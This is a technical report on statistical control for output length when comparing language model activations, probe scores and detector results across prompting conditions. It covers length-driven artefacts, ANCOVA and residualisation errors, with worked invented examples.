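# Controlling for output length when comparing language model activations across prompting conditions

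## What is being compared, and why output length matters

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute each new word. To learn what a prompt does inside a model, researchers often run the same questions under two or more prompts, called conditions, and compare the activations. But a prompt rarely changes only what the researcher intends. An instruction to reflect carefully usually makes a model write far more than an instruction to be brief, and many measures computed from activations vary with the amount of text. Controlling for output length (the number of tokens in the response, not the prompt) means separating the part of a difference between conditions that varies with length from the part that does not. Researchers usually do this with regression, which is easy to run, but it is harder to know what the resulting estimate measures.

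### Activations and what researchers do with them

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds one vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe these vectors as a residual stream, a shared channel that each layer reads from and adds to. In simplified form:

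vector after layer *k* = vector after layer *k* − 1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, which during generation are the tokens in the prompt and those the model has written so far. The feed-forward update transforms each token's vector separately.

The volume of data grows with every token. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. A 100-token response therefore produces about 25 million numbers, and a 400-token response about 98 million. To compare responses, researchers have to reduce this data to an activation measure, one number per response. That usually requires pooling, a rule for turning many per-token values into one, such as taking their mean, their maximum or the value at the last token.

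Work on probes, steering vectors and activation monitors depends on such comparisons. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from activations. Barez and colleagues point out that an accurate probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs to push its output towards some behaviour. An activation monitor reads the activations of a model in use and flags signs of a problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are appealing because the model has already computed the activations, so the only extra computation is running the probe.

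### The standard study

Wu and Henriksson (2026) ran a typical experiment of this kind in *Persona Matters* to find steering vectors for seven character traits. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) that called for the trait and five that called for its opposite. They asked the model 20 questions under both kinds of prompt and kept a response only if a second model gave it at least 50 out of 100 for showing the trait and for coherence. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each response, averaged again over responses, and subtracted one condition's mean from the other's. This difference in means is a vector here, but the same subtraction works for a probe score or any other activation measure.

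One of the seven traits was apathy. Its prompt called for "emotional detachment and minimal engagement", while the opposite prompt called for empathy. The two prompts probably produced responses of different lengths.

Changing the prompt can change output length more than fiftyfold. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) gave the same mathematics problems to several models under 31 different prompts. GPT-4o averaged 586 tokens and 81% accuracy when told to think step by step, 415 tokens and 80% when told to be concise, 185 tokens and 75% when told to use only bullet points, and 10 tokens and 42% when told to give only the final answer. Accuracy fell six percentage points between 586 and 185 tokens, and another 33 between 185 and 10. The missing text included both padding and useful reasoning, which a token count does not distinguish.

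Researchers also cannot predict the length gap from the wording of the prompts. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), an instruction to skip the written reasoning reduced Qwen3-4B-Instruct's output to an average of 24 tokens on school mathematics problems, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, still averaged 575. Prompts unrelated to length can also change it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) studied the diversity of model answers and reports that rewording the prompts changed the median response length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original. A length gap is a reason to check whether length explains a result, but sometimes it does not. In this study, the wording that raised diversity most also made responses about 26% shorter, so extra text could not explain the gain.

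### One case with numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers ask a model the same 100 questions twice, once with the instruction "reflect carefully" and once with "be brief". They apply an uncertainty probe to the model's activations and average its score over the tokens of each response. The brief responses average 100 tokens and have a mean score of 0.30, while the reflective ones average 400 tokens and have a mean score of 0.60. The obvious interpretation of this 0.30 difference is that the reflection prompt puts the model in a more uncertain state.

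Now suppose that longer responses also score higher within each condition, by 0.08 per additional 100 tokens. The reflective responses are 300 tokens longer on average, so length alone would predict a gap of 0.24, leaving 0.06 of the observed gap that length doesn't account for.

Regression does this calculation systematically. Each response can be plotted as a dot on a chart, with its length on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. Regression finds the straight line that best fits the dots, and the line's slope is the change in predicted score for one more token, here 0.0008. A variable used to adjust a comparison, as length is here, is called a covariate. If each condition gets its own line and the two lines share one slope, the vertical gap between them is the adjusted difference. Here the gap is 0.06, which is the difference in score that the regression predicts between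 a reflective and a brief response of equal length.

Whether the prompt's effect is 0.30 or 0.06 depends on why longer responses score higher, and also on what the researchers meant by "effect".

### Why length and activations go together

Sometimes output length affects a measure through arithmetic alone. The highest of 400 token scores tends to be higher than the highest of 100, even if nothing about the model's state has changed. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) dealt with a similar problem in runs of 3,000 to 30,000 tokens. One of its measures was spectral power, the strength of slow oscillations in the size of the activations. The raw value grows with run length even if the oscillations stay the same, so Dadfar also reported a per-token value.

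A prompt can also change the output's length, which in turn changes the model's state. Length is then a mediator, a variable that the condition changes and that itself changes the activation measure. This can happen because everything the model writes becomes input to its next step. If a model has just produced three paragraphs of doubts, those doubts are part of the input for the fourth, so a high uncertainty score at token 350 may be accurate. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that average response activations drifted away from the model's default assistant persona during therapy-like and philosophical conversations, but hardly at all during coding or writing. That drift built up over many turns with a simulated user, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how much happens within a single response. It also suggests that the content of the text matters at least as much as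 its length.

Finally, output length and activations can share a cause. A hard question lengthens the answer and also changes the activations directly. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that harder problems draw longer responses, and they cite earlier work in which probes recovered a problem's difficulty from activations with high accuracy. Difficulty is then a confounder, a variable that influences both length and activations and so makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

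In the invented case, question difficulty cannot have produced the raw gap of 0.30, because both conditions contain the same 100 questions. But it can still distort the adjusted gap. If hard questions draw responses that are both long and uncertain, difficulty accounts for part of the slope of 0.08 per 100 tokens, and subtracting 0.24 removes too much. The two sets of questions can also easily stop matching, which would let difficulty affect the raw gap. A filter like Wu and Henriksson's, which discards responses that fail a quality test, can remove a question from one condition but not the other.

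When the experimenter sets the prompt, the length of the response cannot influence which prompt was used, so calling output length a confounder, as papers in this area often do, is imprecise. The distinction matters in practice because adjusting for something the prompt has changed can introduce bias as well as remove it.

Controlling for length can reverse a correlation, as Gjølbye and colleagues found when they compared easy and hard problems, where other studies compare prompts. They tracked the residual stream from token to token and measured the directness of its path, which is the straight-line distance between the start and end divided by the distance travelled. Longer paths are less direct as a matter of geometry. On 500 competitive-programming problems, difficulty and directness had a strong negative correlation in six models trained to reason, with a median of −0.73. The researchers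 then fitted a regression of directness on the logarithm of length, subtracted the predicted values (a step known as residualisation) and correlated the remainder with difficulty. The median became +0.41, meaning that harder problems went with straighter paths after the adjustment. In matched models without the reasoning training, the adjusted median was −0.04, so the adjustment does not always produce a positive correlation. The researchers do not claim to have found the cause of the association.

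### Two meanings of "a difference in representation"

When researchers report that a prompt changes a model's representations, they may mean the total effect of the prompt: what happens to the activations when they switch the prompt and let the length go where it goes. Or they may mean the effect with length held fixed, which statisticians call a controlled direct effect. Write *A*(*p*, *n*) for the average activation measure when researchers set the prompt to *p* and the output length to *n*. Then

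total effect = *A*(reflect, the lengths "reflect" produces) − *A*(brief, the lengths "brief" produces)

fixed-length effect at *n* tokens = *A*(reflect, *n*) − *A*(brief, *n*)

These are different quantities, so they can differ in size or sign however much data is collected. The fixed-length effect may also vary with *n*. One way to get a single figure is to average it over a common distribution of lengths. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021), a probing study, compared tasks this way after finding that their order could flip depending on the lengths of the input spans.

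The best-known example concerns judged quality, not activations. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, one language model judges the answers of two others and tends to favour long ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as a mediator and estimates what the verdicts would be if both answers had the same length. Telling a version of GPT-4 to be detailed instead of concise raised its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%, a total effect of about 41 points. With length controlled, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%, a gap of about 10 points. Both gaps come from the same answers. Dubois and colleagues preferred the smaller one because they regarded the judge's preference for length as a defect, a view that depends on what the benchmark is for and cannot be derived from the regression.

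With activations, researchers can sometimes hold length fixed experimentally. Nadaf had a model write a response once under a neutral system prompt, then ran the identical tokens through the model after each of two other prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Any difference in activations over those tokens cannot come from the response's content or length. However, neither of these two prompts produced the text, so the experiment captures how a prompt changes the way the model processes a response, but not how it would change what the model writes. Researchers can also record activations at the last token of the prompt, before any output exists, as in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which amounts to measuring a fixed-length effect at *n* = 0.

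Matching outputs on length does not remove length information from the activations. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) found that certain hidden units in Llama-2-13B-Chat carried information about output length and became more active when the prompt was more specific about length. If one prompt tells a model to be brief and another tells it to reflect, its activations may therefore differ partly because it represents a different target length, even when the outputs are equally long.

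The right analysis depends on which of the two quantities is needed. An engineer who wants to know how often a monitor will raise an alarm under a new system prompt needs the total effect, because the monitor will run on responses of the lengths the prompt actually produces. If both conditions use the same questions, the plain difference in means estimates this effect, and adding length as a covariate would remove part of it. A researcher who claims that a reflection prompt changes how the model represents uncertainty, beyond making it write more, needs the fixed-length effect and some account of why long and short responses differ within a condition. Both must first account for any rise in the measure that comes from token count alone, since this can produce a large total effect even when the representation has not changed.

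## How output length changes measurements of activations

Even if every token's activations came from the same distribution under two prompts, many activation measures would differ between 100-token responses and 400-token ones. Researchers can calculate the size and direction of this difference from a measure's formula before collecting data. The table lists the results for six quantities, where σ is the standard deviation of a single token's score.

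| Quantity | Dependence on the number of tokens *n* | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error of a mean score | σ/√*n* | 0.10σ | 0.05σ |
| Mean score when 10 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0 | 10/*n* | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Expected maximum, above the mean (normal scores) | grows roughly as σ√(ln *n*) | 2.5σ | 3.0σ |
| Participation ratio when the true value is 50 | 1/(1/*n* + 1/50) | 33 | 44 |
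| Displacement divided by path length (random walk) | 1/√*n* | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average diagonal attention weight (uniform attention) | about (ln *n* + 0.58)/*n* | 0.052 | 0.016 |

Besides these arithmetic effects, a model's activations also encode how much it has written and how much it has left to write. Adjusting for length can remove this information too.

### Means, maxima and last tokens

If *n* token scores are independent, with the same expected value and variance σ², their mean has that expected value at every length and a variance of σ²/*n*. Shorter responses therefore give noisier means, but not systematically higher or lower ones. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, which makes the mean noisier than this formula implies. If the correlation between adjacent tokens' scores is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the variance is about three times as large, though it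 still falls roughly as 1/*n*.

The noise becomes a bias when researchers compute something non-linear from the mean. The expected squared length of an average vector equals the squared length of the true average plus the total variance divided by *n*, so average vectors from short responses tend to be too long. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines a related case, where each token's vector is an average over a limited number of contexts. The averaging noise adds roughly σ²/(number of contexts) to the variance in every direction, which makes the averages seem to occupy more dimensions than they do. Likewise, when vectors are averaged over the tokens of a response, a collection of short responses will look higher-dimensional than a collection of long ones. The paper corrects for the noise by splitting the contexts into two separate halves and using the covariance between them, since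 independent noise cancels out. Splitting a response is less effective because its tokens are not independent.

Dilution affects the mean itself. If *k* of a response's *n* tokens have score *a* and the rest have score *b*, the mean is *b* + (*k*/*n*)(*a* − *b*). One sentence of doubt therefore shifts the mean a quarter as much in a 400-token response as in a 100-token one. This assumes that *k* stays fixed. If a model expresses doubt throughout, *k* grows in proportion to *n* and the mean doesn't change.

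Scores may also drift as a response goes on. If the score rises by *b* with each token, the response's mean score rises by *b*/2 for each token added. In the invented uncertainty probe example, a drift of 0.0016 per token would produce the whole gap of 0.24 that the regression attributed to length. The formula can't show whether such a drift reflects growing uncertainty or just position in the text.

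The expected maximum token score rises with output length. If tokens are independent and *F*(*x*) is the probability that one scores at most *x*, the probability that all *n* do is *F*(*x*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *n* grows. Correlation between tokens slows the rise, because 400 similar tokens offer fewer chances of an extreme value than 400 independent ones. The rise is one source of false alarms in monitors that use the highest token score.

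Measuring only the last token's activation avoids averaging across tokens or taking an extreme value. But the last token of a longer response is at a later position and has more text before it, so any information about position in its activation affects the measurement.

### Rank and dimensionality

Researchers often want to know how many directions a model's activations occupy. They stack a response's token vectors into a matrix with one row per token and one column per hidden unit. The rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions in it, cannot exceed the number of tokens. A ten-token answer has a rank of at most ten, even in a model with 5,120 hidden units. Subtracting the average vector lowers that limit to nine.

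Rank counts a direction with almost no variance as fully as one with a lot, so researchers often prefer the participation ratio. To compute it, they find the variance λ along each principal direction, then divide the square of the sum of the λs by the sum of their squares. If the variance is spread equally over 50 directions, the result is 50, and very small extra variances barely change it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that this estimate is strongly biased in small samples. For a matrix with *P* rows and *Q* columns sampled from a much larger one,

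average of 1/estimate ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/true value

The column term matters when researchers record only some of the units. When they record all of them, only the row term remains. The table's figures of 33 and 44, for a true value of 50, come from this second case.

Longer responses make activations look higher-dimensional when measured across the tokens of a single response, but lower-dimensional when measured across a set of averaged responses. If a reflection prompt lengthens responses, the added length alone could therefore make the prompt seem to "expand" a model's representations in the first analysis, and could hide a real expansion in the second.

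Chun and colleagues traced the bias to terms in the calculation that use the same row or column more than once, and built an estimator that leaves those terms out. Its results stayed stable across sample sizes on both brain recordings and language model activations. The derivation assumes that rows are sampled independently, but consecutive tokens aren't independent, so the estimator may not remove all of the length dependence within a response.

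### Paths and attention weights

A random walk is a useful baseline for measures of the path that activations take from token to token. Suppose the path has *n* independent steps, with a typical size *s* and no preferred direction. The expected squared displacement is *ns²*, because the products of different steps average to zero. The walk travels a distance of about *ns* but ends about *s*√*n* from its start, so the ratio of displacement to distance is about 1/√*n*.

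*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this ratio to measure how efficiently a model reasons. It computes the ratio from middle-layer activations for 50 samples per task and reports the mean, treating low values as winding paths. A task with longer answers can therefore get a lower efficiency score even if the activations change in the same way at every step.

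But real activations may not follow a random walk. If they drift steadily in one direction, the ratio levels off above zero. If they jump around within a bounded region, the displacement stops growing and the ratio falls as 1/*n*. Dividing by 1/√*n* would overcorrect in the first case and undercorrect in the second. Gjølbye and colleagues also tried 1/√*n* in place of the logarithm of length in their regression for this measure.

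Attention weights depend on position because each attention head (one of several parallel units in a transformer layer) distributes a total weight of 1 over the current token and the ones before it. If the head spreads the weight evenly, the weight of the token at position *i* on itself is 1/*i*. These self-weights form the diagonal of the attention matrix, and their average over the first *n* positions is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*, which falls almost as fast as 1/*n*. Since *i* also counts prompt tokens, self-weights change much less over a response that follows a long prompt. After a 1,000-token prompt, the self-weight falls only from 1/1,001 to 1/1,400 over a 400-token response.

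### How much length can inflate a result

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, measured the practical effect of these dependencies on hallucination detectors, which use a model's internal values to flag false or unsupported statements. They identified three channels through which length enters the scores:

- **Hidden states.** One detector, LLM-Check, averages the logarithms of the variances along principal directions, and its centring step adds a term that grows as log(*n* − 1). Another, EigenTrack, compares the variances with a reference distribution whose edges move with *n*.
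- **Attention.** LLM-Check also has a score based on the attention diagonal, where the expected weight is 1/*i*. A third detector, LapEigvals, uses sums of attention weights that mix a token's position with the length of the text.
- **Output probabilities.** Averages of the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions are fairly robust, since only their variance depends on length. Their extremes still grow with *n*.

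Dahlem and colleagues evaluated the detectors with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response has a higher score than a randomly chosen accurate one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A detector that used only response length reached an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, a benchmark in which hallucinated responses are usually longer. It reached 0.74 on MedHallu, a medical benchmark, and 0.56 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Any activation measure that tracks length could therefore do very well on HaluEval without containing any information about truth.

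To control for this, Dahlem and colleagues computed a length-controlled AUROC in four steps:

1. Sort the responses by length and divide them into bins of equal size. Use the smallest number of bins for which every bin has at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one accurate response, and the rank correlation between score and length within each bin is below 0.10 in either direction.
2. Within each bin, regress the score on length and subtract the prediction.
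3. Compute the AUROC of what remains in each bin.
4. Average the bins, weighting each by its number of hallucinated–accurate pairs. A bin with 20 of each has 400 pairs, while one with 39 and 1 has only 39.

Length alone then has an AUROC of about 0.50 by construction. The detectors' raw AUROCs were up to 0.28 higher than their controlled ones. The inflation was about 0.09 for features based on hidden states and roughly zero for output uncertainty. For a measure of attention bottlenecks, the paper gives a figure for only one small model on one benchmark, where the inflation was 0.13. The paper's own attention features still scored between 0.62 and 0.84 after the control, so length did not explain all of their success.

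The controlled scores have two weaknesses. Dahlem and colleagues used the correct labels to decide whether high or low values of a feature indicated hallucination, so the scores measure how much signal a feature carries, not how well a finished detector would work. On HaluEval, the share of hallucinated responses ranged from a few percent in the shortest quarter to about 99% in the longest, so the controlled result comes mostly from responses of middle length, where both hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses occur.

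Correcting a feature for length with a formula is no substitute for checking whether the corrected feature still correlates with length. One eigenvalue-based feature in GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing it by √*n* changed the correlation to −0.61, which is almost as strong in the opposite direction.

### Length as something the model represents

So far, this report has treated length as a property of the sample, like the number of people in a survey. A model also needs some information about length to finish a sentence, a table or an argument, and several groups have found that information in the activations.

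In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven datasets. One probe predicted the response's total length from the activations at the prompt's last token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its average error for Llama-3.1-8B was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary had an error of 50.5 tokens, so part of the probe's improvement over the median came from the wording of the question. No predictor that uses only the prompt can be exact, because the model samples its words at random. Ten responses to the same question typically differed by 30 to 35 tokens.

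A second probe estimated the number of tokens remaining at every point in the response, with an error of 37 tokens on the same problems. Subtracting one from the first probe's estimate for each token generated gave an error of 44, so the activations contained more information about length as the response went on. When Merzouk and colleagues trained probes on shuffled targets, the error rose to about 67, close to the 70 for a constant guess, so the real probe's accuracy did not come just from having many parameters.

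The estimate also changed with the content of the text. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often marks the start of a correction, but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. The rise could mean that the model had found more work to do, but the probe may simply have learned a large weight for the word "Wait". The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

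A model may not use the information a probe can decode, so Merzouk and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Llama's activations during generation. The average response ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on the sign and strength of the addition, compared with 227 tokens without this change. Adding the direction can therefore change response length, but the researchers did not compare it with random directions, and they chose the layer and the range of strengths after seeing the results of a sweep.

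For shorter texts, there is better evidence that a model uses its own length information. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a set number of words and a given last word. They paired prompts that differed only in the number, such as 8 and 12, and kept pairs for which the model wrote the same first seven words. They then copied activations from the 8-word run into the 12-word run, at the token "-word" that follows the number in the prompt, and checked whether this made the model more likely to write the final word early. It did when they copied at layers from about 4 to 18, but hardly at all at later layers, which suggests that information about the target length moves to later tokens at layer 18.

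Three attention heads in that layer drew on the "-word" token. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one at the end, and their combined output peaked just before the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

The model can infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted a third of the same length. Substituting activations from the ends of two shorter strings made it predict a shorter third string. The model also represented stated and inferred lengths similarly. When the researchers matched activations across types of prompt by similarity, the corresponding lengths had a nearly linear relationship (r² between 0.93 and 0.97). The geometry resembled one that earlier research had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it to determine where to break lines. These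 experiments involved sentences of up to a few dozen words and strings of up to 50 characters, so they do not establish that the same heads control the length of a 400-token argument.

Activations also contain information about how much the model has written so far. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* trained small neural networks to predict the number of tokens written so far in a summary. Predictions from the output of the second layer's attention explained up to 99% of the variance in that number. The best single hidden unit in Llama-2-13B-Chat explained 38% when the prompt gave detailed length instructions and 11% when it gave none.

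In the same model without further training, multiplying the most predictive units by a negative number lengthened summaries. In one example, multiplying ten units by −10 lengthened a summary from seven words to 19. Multiplying the most predictive units by a positive number shortened summaries only under the detailed length instructions, not when the prompt just gave the number of tokens to delete. Changing the least predictive units had no effect. The method failed in models with grouped-query attention, a more efficient design that many newer models use, unless the researchers first fine-tuned those models on the task.

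If a prompt changes how long an output the model plans to write, subtracting everything that varies with output length from the activations removes part of the prompt's real effect. That may be right if the claim is about uncertainty alone, but not if the claim is that the prompt leaves the representation unchanged. The "Wait" result suggests that the subtraction can be a problem even for claims about uncertainty. If reconsidering an answer raises both the model's uncertainty and the amount it still has to write, regression on length will also remove some of the uncertainty signal.

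### Separating arithmetic from content

A more targeted correction is to compare each response with randomised data of the same size. For every attention matrix, Dahlem and colleagues generated 50 random ones with the same entropy (a measure of how widely the attention spreads) and calculated how many standard deviations the real value was from the random average. If a measure rises with *n* through arithmetic alone, it should rise equally in the random matrices, so the comparison should cancel the effect. For their bottleneck measure, this correction raised the raw AUROC on HaluEval from 0.69 to 0.77 in BERT and from 0.70 to 0.75 in GPT-2, but lowered it slightly in Pythia-160M, from 0.97 to 0.94. The result still depends on which features the random data preserve, and the correction doesn't remove differences in content that accompany length.

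Researchers can also choose a measure that depends less on length. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied 14 models on multiple-choice questions, using the covariance between activations at different token positions. The main statistic was effective rank, which, like the participation ratio, counts directions according to how much variance they hold. Effective rank fell to a minimum in the middle layers and then rose again.

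Eliasof tested how well seven covariates predicted the depth of this curve's minimum and how far the rank rose afterwards, across 19,880 combinations of prompt and model. The covariates included the number of tokens and characters, the number and length of the answer options, and the overall size of the activations. Together they explained only 5.38% of the variance in the minimum's depth, but 61.98% of the variance in the later rise.

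The formulas suggest that output length affects how much effective rank rises more than it affects the layer where the rank is lowest. Effective rank cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a longer text leaves more room for it to rise. The layer of the minimum is found by comparing layers within one text, which all have the same number of tokens, and a factor that multiplies the rank equally at all layers does not move the minimum. A researcher comparing "reflect carefully" with "be brief" could therefore trust a shift in the layer of the minimum more than a larger rise.

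The two percentages cover all seven covariates at once, so they do not isolate the effect of length. They also concern prompt length, whereas output length depends partly on the model. The 5.38% figure may be low partly because the main analysis sampled only five depths per model, which made small shifts hard to detect.

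## Regression adjustment with one slope for all conditions

The simplest way to adjust for length is to fit one regression to the responses from every condition, with the same slope on length in each:

*y* = *a* + *d* · condition + *b* · length + error

Here *y* is the activation measure for one response, and "condition" is 0 for prompt A and 1 for prompt B. The fit gives two parallel lines, and *d*, the vertical distance between them, is the adjusted difference. Statisticians call this common-slope model analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. *A unified analysis of regression adjustment in randomized experiments* (2022) traces it to Ronald Fisher, who proposed it in 1932 to unify regression with the analysis of variance. *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) contrasts Fisher's version with a later one by Lin, in which each condition has its own slope.

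Least squares, the usual fitting method, puts each condition's line through that condition's average point (its mean length and mean score). Subtracting one average point from the other gives

adjusted difference = raw difference − *b* × difference in mean length

*Covariate-adjusted Fisher randomization tests for the average treatment effect* (2020) proves this for data from any source. The proof is algebraic, so the result holds even if the relationship with length is curved or length has no effect. Whether the adjusted difference is meaningful therefore depends on *b*. The regression estimates *b* only from variation within conditions, that is, from how scores differ between longer and shorter responses to the same prompt.

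### A worked example

The following data are invented. Length *x* is in hundreds of tokens, and the score could come from any probe.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 100 |
| Mean length | 2 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of length | 1 | 1 |
| Line relating score to length | 1.0 + 0.2*x* | 0.4 + 0.4*x* |
| Standard deviation of scores around the line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean score | 1.4 | 2.4 |

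The raw gap is 1.0. Both conditions have the same number of responses and the same spread of lengths, so the common slope is the plain average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.3 per 100 tokens. It fits neither condition exactly, and the real distance between the two lines changes with length. Responses in B are 300 tokens longer on average, so the adjusted difference is 1.0 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.10.

The standard error of the adjusted difference is

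0.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100 + 3²/200) ≈ 0.13

where 200 is the sum of the squared distances between each response's length and its condition's mean. The last term under the root makes up more than two-thirds of the total. It is there because the adjustment multiplies any error in the slope by three, the difference in mean length. The raw gap has a standard error of only 0.08, so adjusting for length has made the comparison less precise.

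In clinical trials, ANCOVA adjustment usually makes estimates more precise. Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that this gain comes from covariates that predict the outcome but are unrelated to the treatment. Output length is usually related to the prompt, so adjusting for it may not improve precision. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference at equal length runs from about −0.15 to 0.35, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one a third as large as the raw gap.

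### Subtracting length first

Researchers often adjust in two steps instead. They regress the measure on length across all responses, ignoring condition, and subtract the predictions. Then they compare the average residual (what is left over) in the two conditions. This gives a different answer from the one-step adjustment, although the two calculations look similar.

Across all 200 responses in the example, the slope is 0.323 instead of 0.3, because the line also has to climb from the cluster of A responses to the cluster of B responses. Subtracting 0.323 × 3 from the raw gap leaves 0.03, less than a third of the adjusted difference. In general,

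two-step difference = (1 − *r*²) × adjusted difference

where *r* is the correlation between condition and length, here 0.83. The reason is that the overall slope is a weighted average of two others. One is the slope within conditions, with weight 1 − *r*². The other is the slope of the line joining the two average points, with weight *r*². That second line accounts for the whole raw gap by construction, so the first step removes a share *r*² of the gap whatever its cause.

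Dixon (2021), in *Biases from Non-Simultaneous Regression with Correlated Covariates*, derived the same shrinkage for supernova measurements. Some cosmologists had corrected each supernova's brightness for the shape of its light curve before looking for a relationship with the mass of its galaxy. Light-curve shape and galaxy mass are correlated (−0.25 to −0.37 in five sets of observations), so the first correction absorbed part of the mass effect. In Dixon's simulations, the two-step estimate had to be multiplied by 1.11 to 2.07, depending on the dataset, to recover the true effect. The bias can be larger in prompt studies, because a prompt may change length so much that *r* is far higher in absolute value than in astronomy.

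The two-step method also gives the wrong uncertainty. Yu and colleagues quote an older result by Maxwell that a test on residuals is too conservative if the residuals come from the overall slope, and gives too many false positives if they come from the slope within conditions. For the example, the last column of the table shows the probability that a test at the 5% level gives a significant difference when the true adjusted difference is zero.

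| Procedure | Estimated gap | Reported standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint regression | 0.10 | 0.13 | 5% |
| Subtract the overall slope, then compare | 0.03 | 0.07 | under 0.1% |
| Subtract the within-condition slope, then compare | 0.10 | 0.07 | about 28% |

The third procedure gives the right estimate, but its standard error is calculated as if the slope were known exactly. A fourth procedure fits a separate regression, with its own intercept, in each condition and subtracts the fitted values. It is useless for comparing means because the residuals in each condition average exactly zero, so the difference between conditions is always zero.

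Researchers outside AI have long made these mistakes. *On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found tests on residuals in 8% of the papers that the *Journal of Animal Ecology* published in 1999, and concluded that such tests should never replace ANCOVA. In *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018) examined four accounting settings and found significant bias in several of them, with errors in both directions.

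### Fitting condition and length together

The easiest way to control for length is to include it with condition in the same regression. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem explains why this works and how to get the same coefficient in steps when a joint fit is impractical. In the version in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the coefficient on condition equals the one from a regression whose only predictor is the residual from regressing condition on length. Condition must be residualised, but also residualising the outcome does not change the coefficient.

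In the example, regressing the 0-or-1 condition variable on length leaves residuals that average −0.154 in A and 0.154 in B, a difference of 0.308 instead of 1. The score residuals differ by 0.0308, and dividing this by 0.308 gives 0.10. The two-step method went wrong because it removed length from the score but treated the remaining difference as the effect of a full one-unit change in condition.

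The standard error from the last regression needs a correction because the software does not account for the degrees of freedom used in earlier steps. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the formula. With 200 responses, the correction increases the standard error by about half a percent.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, studied the link between a model's confidence and the length of its answers, with correctness as the covariate. Their confidence measure was high when the model put most of its probability on one option for the first word of an answer. Less confident answers tended to be longer, but this might be because wrong answers were both longer and less confident. Gabriel and Wang therefore subtracted the linear effect of correctness from both confidence and length, then correlated the remainders. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation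 went from −0.16 to −0.02 on one set of trivia questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another.

### Repeated questions

The standard errors above assume that all 200 responses are independent, but in most prompt comparisons they are not, because researchers ask the same questions under every prompt. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, asked five language models 68 questions, with prompts and responses in English or Norwegian. English responses averaged 428 words after an English prompt and 268 after a Norwegian one. To analyse length, they gave each question a random intercept, which is its own baseline, drawn from a distribution that the statistical model estimates. Researchers can add the same term to a common-slope model of an activation measure.

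Ignoring repeated questions can make a standard error too large or too small. It can be too large if some questions raise the score under both prompts, because the difference between prompts then varies less from question to question than the scores do. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a paired standard error for this case, which is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. The standard error can be too small if each question has many sampled responses under one prompt, because ten answers to one question carry less information than single answers to ten questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for this by resampling whole questions to estimate uncertainty.

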